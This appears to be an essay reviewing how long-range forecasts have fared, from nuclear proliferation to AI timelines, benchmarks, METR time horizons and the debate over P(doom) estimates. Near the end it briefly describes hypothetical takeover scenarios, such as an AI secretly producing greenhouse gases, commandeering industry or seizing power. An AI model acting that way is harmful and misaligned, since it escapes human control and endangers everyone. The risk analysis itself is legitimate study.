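| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, nuclear specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, and the others had 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Their resolution, which measures this ability, was 0.046, twice the others' 0.023. Both groups were well calibrated. At the 25-year horizon, specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and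 9% to those that didn't. The others had given 52% and 13%.

The nuclear specialists overestimated the risk less than the other forecasters did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they studied. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

According to Tetlock and colleagues, the average Brier score worsened by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons. Error therefore grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders, though the rates are rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. The difference doesn't simply reflect how many events happened, because the baseline's score worsened by 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years.

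Forecasters' advantage over the baseline doesn't always shrink steadily as the horizon lengthens. On borders, they were about 36% better than the baseline at ten years and only 12% better at 25. But nuclear specialists were no better than the baseline at five years, about 67% better at ten and 50% better at 25. Five years was too short to reveal their skill because only one country on the lists had declared itself a nuclear power by then, which left almost nothing for a specialist to get right.

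Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most when they were looking 25 years ahead. A more elaborate method that tries to combine different people's information did best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists may have useful private knowledge about the next decade, but that much of the disagreement about later decades is noise.

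The forecasters also struggled to work out how a risk adds up over longer periods. People who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly raised their later forecasts too little. Nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures. An engineer can learn this arithmetic without feedback, but it gives the right answer only if the risk stays constant from one period to the next.

### What sceptics and optimists make of the results

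Sceptics about long-range forecasting can point out that Tetlock and colleagues chose questions that gave forecasters a chance of success. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, and anyone who followed the news in 1997 could have said that Sweden was unlikely to build a nuclear weapon. The researchers admit this, describing the questions as easy and the period as calm. Specialists also did no better than others on borders, so a sceptic could treat their success on nuclear weapons as one lucky result out of two.

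Tetlock and colleagues reply that the nuclear specialists still did better when the comparison covered only difficult cases. One version included only countries that became nuclear powers, which is a poor test of skill because anyone who gave every country a high probability would have passed. A fairer version added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which worried governments but never declared a weapon. The specialists did better there too, so it is hard to attribute their success to easy questions alone.

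The nuclear results depend on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists, and each of the three counted, or could have counted, at more than one time horizon. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate questions, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how independent the questions are. Tetlock and colleagues report an effect size of 0.40 for the specialists' advantage, which is the average difference in scores divided by how much that difference varied between questions. They imagine a sceptic who predicts an effect of zero, give or take 0.1, and an optimist who predicts 0.2, give or take 0.15. If all 126 questions were independent, a result of 0.40 would favour the optimist by about 30 to 1. If they were worth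 only twelve independent questions, it would favour the optimist by less than 2 to 1. The second case seems closer to the truth, so a reasonable sceptic should become only a little less sceptical.

Some subjects may be predictable decades ahead even if others aren't, and researchers may be able to learn which are which. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists did better because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists know much less about why borders change. Forecasts that rest on tested physics have also done better, which fits this explanation. But the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and two topics aren't enough to test it.

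Successful specialists may also have relied on a few simple questions. Tetlock and colleagues think one could reproduce many of their forecasts by asking whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its survival was at risk, and whether alliances or sanctions could persuade it to stop. In 1997, one specialist named South Asia and North Korea as the main worries, said India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers, and put North Korea five to ten years away. All three forecasts came true. An outsider can examine this kind of reasoning before the outcome is known, though it is easy to find one impressive explanation after the fact.

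Asking for reasons can also reveal disagreements that a single probability hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine one forecaster who gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it survives. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it does. Both give an 18% chance of a nuclear North Korea, so they would get the same Brier score. The government survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each forecaster was right about one part and badly wrong about the other. Scoring the parts separately would show which forecaster to trust on politics and which on weapons.

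A good long-range record can depend on a rare event not happening. In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

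The same forecasters also made longer-range forecasts, for which the specialists' record doesn't help a reader choose between the two groups. Specialists put the chance of nuclear use at 29% within fifty years and 40% within a hundred, and the others put it at 30% and 42%.

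## How forecasts of advanced AI have fared

People who forecast advanced AI are predicting machines that nobody has built yet, and they often disagree about what would count as one. The nuclear specialists of 1997, by contrast, were predicting who would acquire a weapon first built half a century earlier. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would pass for a human in conversation about 30% of the time, and many people have since offered dates for AI that can match human abilities.

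### Predictions that AI was twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI that researchers had collected from writings since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually the midpoint if the author gave a range. For surveys he used the median answer, so a survey of many experts counted the same as one enthusiast's prediction.

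The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove her wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date was within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them.

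A forecast that always puts advanced AI twenty years away can be reasonable. A forecaster who thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should give a median date twenty years ahead, and should do the same a decade later if she still believes 3.4%. However, ten years without advanced AI is some evidence that 3.4% was too high, so she needs to have seen progress to justify keeping that estimate.

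Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. They thought one column identified experts, but it recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

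Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. "AGI researchers" here means people trying to build artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to enter that field. The groups were very small, and the table lists only predictions, so it can't show whether expertise made anyone more accurate. Only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012, and one made in 2010 for 2030 could not yet have failed.

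The theoretical case against these predictions holds despite the error. Forecasting the arrival of AI has most of the features that Shanteau associated with poor expert judgement, above all the lack of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that forecasters could partly make up for this by splitting the problem into parts and making interim predictions that others can check. Few of the forecasters in their collection had done so.

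### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to collect checkable forecasts of this kind ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other threats. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives the reverse.

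According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants could earn money for persuading others and for predicting other participants' forecasts. The institute plans to compare people's accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If enough of the questions can be scored, the comparison will show whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over decades, which Tetlock's earlier studies were too small or too short to establish.

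The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

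Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

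The experts' forecasts may reflect the views of people who study catastrophes more than those of people who build AI systems. Analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to risks from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met, though he met only a small fraction of them.

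### How the first forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the outcome of each of four AI tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
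| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would do this well gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The comparison is harsh because AI beat expectations on all four tests, so anyone who overestimated AI in general would have scored well.

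The experts' AI forecasts were clearly closer, but four questions are weak evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes. If together they counted as only one independent question, the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1.

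Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. This should worry the engineer forecasting hydrogen lorries.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

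The AI and climate experts expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The two groups of experts were largely different people, so this doesn't show that the same individuals were optimistic about both fields. But specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in 2022 AI may simply have been the field where that tendency made forecasts more accurate.

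Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored on average 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

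Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, though, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. This is surprising, since the participants had months to research and discuss their answers.

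But the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have been badly wrong about AI test scores. The overall result is a good reason to start with a trend and depart from it cautiously, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad medal.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about AI risk

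The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had been the most or least worried about AI, outsiders would have had some reason to share their view.

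A correlation near zero could partly reflect luck in the short-range scores. If lasting skill explained a quarter of the differences in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.2. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament could easily have missed a weak relationship.

A more basic problem is that the two sides' shorter-range forecasts were too similar for scores to separate them. When the institute compared the participants most and least concerned about AI, it found surprisingly high agreement on 45 such indicators, so scoring more questions of this kind wouldn't help.

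Questions due to resolve in 2030 may better show whether superforecasters or experts are more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, almost the same gap as in the earlier fusion example, so a yes would strongly favour the experts' forecast. Both groups expect a no, which would provide little evidence about which forecast was better.

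After the tournament, an outsider still knows little more than that careful people disagree about AI risk, and he has no scores to help him decide whose forecasts to believe. Whether governments should use AI-risk probabilities despite this lack of evidence is a separate dispute.

### More underestimates of test scores

Forecasters underestimated AI progress both before and after the 2022 tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Progress was much faster than they expected, and forecasters underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. Steinhardt concluded that machine learning experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts did better than the superforecasters,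 so neither group has been consistently more accurate about AI benchmarks.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts in AI, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

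The median expert therefore expected to wait five years for a result that arrived almost at once. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The earlier leading models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A median also doesn't show how surprised the experts should have been, because someone whose median is 14% might have given a score of 33% a fair chance. The panellists also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

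Forecasters kept making the same mistake about tests that give quick feedback, perhaps because the feedback went to different people. Most of the panellists surveyed in 2025 hadn't had their own 2021 forecasts scored, and people learn less from reading about others' errors than from seeing their own. The record may also exaggerate the error, since people write more about surprising AI test results than about expected ones.

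Test scores are also hard to extrapolate because they can't rise above 100%. They often rise slowly, then rapidly, then slowly again. Suppose the odds of a correct answer triple every six months. Starting from 1%, the score goes to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and 88%. A straight line through the first three scores would give a final score of 23% instead of 88%. Extending the trend in the odds would give the right answer, but a forecaster has to choose between these methods before she knows which will work.

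### Scores, revisions and self-grading

Many claims about how AI forecasts have fared concern forecasts that nobody has scored by comparing them with outcomes. Revising a forecast before the outcome is known, usually in response to new evidence, can make it more accurate but doesn't test the forecaster's skill.

Forecast dates for advanced AI have mostly moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, describes AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the median forecast date for machines that could outperform humans at every task was 2060. A year later, it was 2047.

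Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for general AI on Metaculus has fallen from about fifty years to about five. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) was much more cautious. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

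Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the case for those dates. It would be persuasive if the methods were independent, but the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models all see the same new AI systems, and many read each other's forecasts. If recent progress has misled one group, it has probably misled the others. Sarma and colleagues also say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

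A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to make her predicted date for advanced AI earlier should move the date now. A long series of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that she reacts too slowly to evidence, but one or two revisions show little.

Some individual forecasters have revised their forecasts in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at an AI safety organisation lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress he had thought possible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that several new models beat its author's expectations, some even after he had allowed for the previous surprise.

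The AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, regularly revises its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. They changed their dates partly because of results from new AI models and a new version of the measurements their forecasting model relies on. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that both dates had since moved slightly earlier, though none of these revisions shows whether either date is right.

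Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* have also been graded by the forecasters who made them. They know better than anyone what they meant, but they have the strongest reason to read an ambiguous sentence generously. A scenario is especially hard to grade because it is written as a story, without a probability and a scoring rule for each event.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions don't always judge them favourably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed predictions for 2026 that she had made on 14 January. Within weeks, her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative. She deserves credit for admitting this so early, but her judgement was an interim one because most of the year was still to come.

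Outside graders have less reason to be lenient than forecasters who grade themselves. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site is anonymous and chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. Some verdicts also depend on interpretation, such as what counts as software joining the workforce.

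| Forecast | Status | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 38 questions | Scored | The organisers |
| Expert panel's 14% for a coding test in 2026 | Already exceeded | The organisers |
| Five prominent public predictions | Scored, one correct | Anonymous outsiders |
| Planned Obsolescence's forecasts for 2026 | Judged early | The forecaster |
| AI Futures Project's automated coder date | Revised | Nobody yet |
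| AI Impacts survey dates | Revised | Nobody yet |

Only one prediction on the Ledger's list came true, and the tournament's superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance. The superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do in a mathematics contest, while the prominent figures overestimated its effect on jobs. These sets of forecasts are small and selected, but they suggest that people don't consistently err in one direction about AI. Whether they overestimate or underestimate it may depend on whether they are predicting a test score or a change in the world.

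### Scaling laws and task horizons

One of the oldest successes in AI forecasting came from extrapolating a measured quantity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. Extending the line predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and one did. Chess suited this approach because players and programs already shared a rating scale based on who beat whom. However, the forecast looked only two years ahead, and people remember it because it was right.

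Scaling laws extend the same idea to the training of language models. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, from the amount of computing power used to train it. A simple version is:

loss = L + A × (computing power)^(−α)

L is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove, while A and α come from fitting the curve to existing models. If α were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would cut the removable part by about 11%. Developers can fit the curve to small models, predict the loss of a larger one, then train it to check the prediction. They get feedback within months and can repeat the process, which makes this one of the few parts of AI forecasting where a method can build a track record.

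A successful prediction of this kind shows that the curve continues to a larger model. It doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do, or how much computing power companies will buy in 2036, which depends on money, chips and electricity.

METR's time horizons are closer to practical work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be:

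future horizon = H × 2^(t/d)

METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 320 minutes. METR later found that its figures for recent models were up to 20% too high, but this one still illustrates how such a forecast works. Going from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings. At the rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, that would take about 15 months. At the rate since 2019, one doubling about every 196 days, it would take about 32 months. Forecasters have to decide how much of the past to use, and here using the longer period more than doubles the expected wait.

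Forecasts can also exceed what current tests can measure. In May 2026 METR said that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To score a forecast of month-long horizons, somebody would have to build a set of much longer tasks and pay people to complete them for comparison.

Researchers can measure forecasting ability in a similar way. On ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters, GPT-4 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later, improved on this with 0.101. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute judged that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting.

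He works with a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has a stake in the result. Good Judgment has the opposite stake because it offers the services of superforecasters. It complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters left out the nuance of the full report. Both sides can cite scores, which makes this dispute easier to settle than most. But ForecastBench can score only questions with known outcomes, so parity there doesn't show that an AI system can forecast events in 2046.

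### From measured trends to general AI

Even if the time horizon reaches a month on the date projected from the trend, a forecaster who concludes that AI can do most jobs would also have to assume that the tests cover every important ability and that success on them carries over to ordinary work, where instructions are vaguer and there is no automatic marking scheme. Predicting the effects on employment would require further assumptions about costs, laws and what customers will accept.

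Armstrong and Sotala separate progress that needs only hard work and money, which they call grind, from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well because the efforts of many engineers tend to average out, but they can't forecast insights with any precision. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A trend in computing power or test scores predicts general AI only if grind is enough to get there. Armstrong and Sotala found that people who argued from such trends often didn't defend the assumption that grind was enough.

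METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, would triple. When asked to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, participants gave higher forecasts, but the medians were still only 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Most participants therefore thought this acceleration unlikely even under that assumption.

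Participants thought they would learn very little from AI outscoring humans on day-long research tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. Month-long projects were a better milestone, but nobody had a standard test for them.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also depends on businesses putting the machines to work, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 69-year delay. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Answers this sensitive to wording can't be precise forecasts, even when many experts give them.

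Outcomes are also hard to define. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as achieved when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company may never have to make that choice, so a judge would have to guess what it would do. The tournament's question about AGI depends on what Nick Bostrom says, and the expert panel's depends on what most panellists think. Rules like these let organisers score the forecasts, but the scores then partly measure how well people predict opinions.

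Questions that ask forecasters to predict a later judgement about AI are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its panel, misreported one such question, and the institute corrected the report after a blogger called titotal found the error.

Some forecasts about advanced AI avoid most of these problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Mathematicians have an established process for deciding whether a proof is correct, though they could still argue about how much help counts as substantial.

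Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts have no scored results on questions about general AI from which to judge whether, as a group, they expect too much or too little.

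## Whether AI-risk probabilities deserve trust without a track record

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Harford (2026) also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in *The problem with P(doom)*. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

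People call the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Such estimates can't have the usual kind of track record, because nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. A government considering restrictions on AI still has to decide how much weight to give these estimates.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known case for ignoring these numbers is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024. Their argument has five steps:

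1. A forecaster can support a probability with past frequencies, a tested theory or her own judgement.
2. AI catastrophe has no suitable past cases to count and no tested theory.
3. That leaves personal judgement, which a sceptic has reason to trust only if the forecaster has shown skill at similar forecasts.
4. Nobody can measure skill at forecasting events like this one.
5. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on the numbers.

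Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accident rates of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Theory can help when there is no direct record of an event. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests helps them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

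The last step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on their political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to researchers or companies forecasting AI risk for their own purposes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor haven't revised their argument. In autumn 2026 they republished it as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface saying that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. The preface also says that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and that they generally favour putting numbers on forecasts. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. In an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he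 included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

### Past cases and tested theories

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a lack of precedent is a matter of degree. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, forecasters had no earlier departures to count, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could count failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons. A forecaster can't tell from either one whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

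The lack of a precedent for human extinction isn't evidence that the risk is low. People can only look up the base rate if they haven't gone extinct, so they would find zero however large the risk had been. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate is zero and argues that estimates should start there. But a forecaster who literally starts at 0% can never raise her estimate, whatever the evidence.

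Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the 2024 essay within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She points out that nuclear escalation also has very few precedents, and that governments still need to think about which actions would make it more likely. She also describes a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd put the probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident denials. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those three forecasts would get Brier penalties of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. The crowd was clearly responding to evidence, but this is one success, chosen after the outcome was known, and countries have invaded their neighbours many times before.

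Her better argument is that numbers make disagreements precise. She imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. Because of that difference, if the attack happened, the first might raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%.

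The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her starting estimate of one in a million. This was presumably a slip, but it supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if she had only called the risk "negligible". However, someone can remove every contradiction from her estimates and still be badly wrong.

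A tested theory can establish the odds of something that has never happened. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. People could trust that answer without a record of earlier atomic explosions because they could check the physics behind it.

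AI researchers have no theory of this kind. Some estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than those behind asteroid forecasts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

Well-understood physics can still rule out particular routes to extinction, but only in combination with guesses about what an AI could do without anyone stopping it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a 2025 RAND study which found that the world has too few usable nuclear warheads to kill everyone, though a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. RAND couldn't rule out an AI secretly producing huge quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. The article objects that an AI able to commandeer that much industry could presumably build more warheads too.

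### Whether anyone can demonstrate skill

An election forecaster's excellent record wouldn't persuade anyone that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is similarly remote from the questions on which forecasters have earned their scores. Hickman replies that people who keep being right about AI progress probably understand it better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results and economic effects. For extinction, the evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because there was no clear link in the persuasion tournament between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about AI risk.

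Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. They consider two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that reliably telling which one is better would take on the order of a trillion questions with Brier scores, or a hundred million with a logarithmic scoring rule.

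The trillion figure comes largely from assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the effect of luck much larger than the tiny difference between them. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and luck affects both scores equally on the rest. With the other assumptions unchanged, the better forecaster would then get the better Brier score about 95% of the time after roughly 100,000 questions. About 1,000 questions would be enough if they all concerned events with chances below 1%.

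That is still a lot of independent questions, but an organiser might find enough of them about industrial accidents or bank failures. Skill at judging rare events may therefore be measurable. The main obstacle to applying such a track record to AI risk is that someone who judges industrial accidents well may be no better than anyone else at judging AI.

Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict the chances of disasters caused by AI. The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. The forecasters put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People may be able to score the forecasts of smaller disasters, but those scores may not show whether to trust the forecasts of larger ones. Astronomers can count small asteroids, which obey the same physics as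 large ones, but an expensive AI-assisted fraud may have little in common with an AI seizing power.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This seems plausible. They also argue, less convincingly, that the logarithmic scoring rule pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range because its penalty for a wrong 0% is unlimited.

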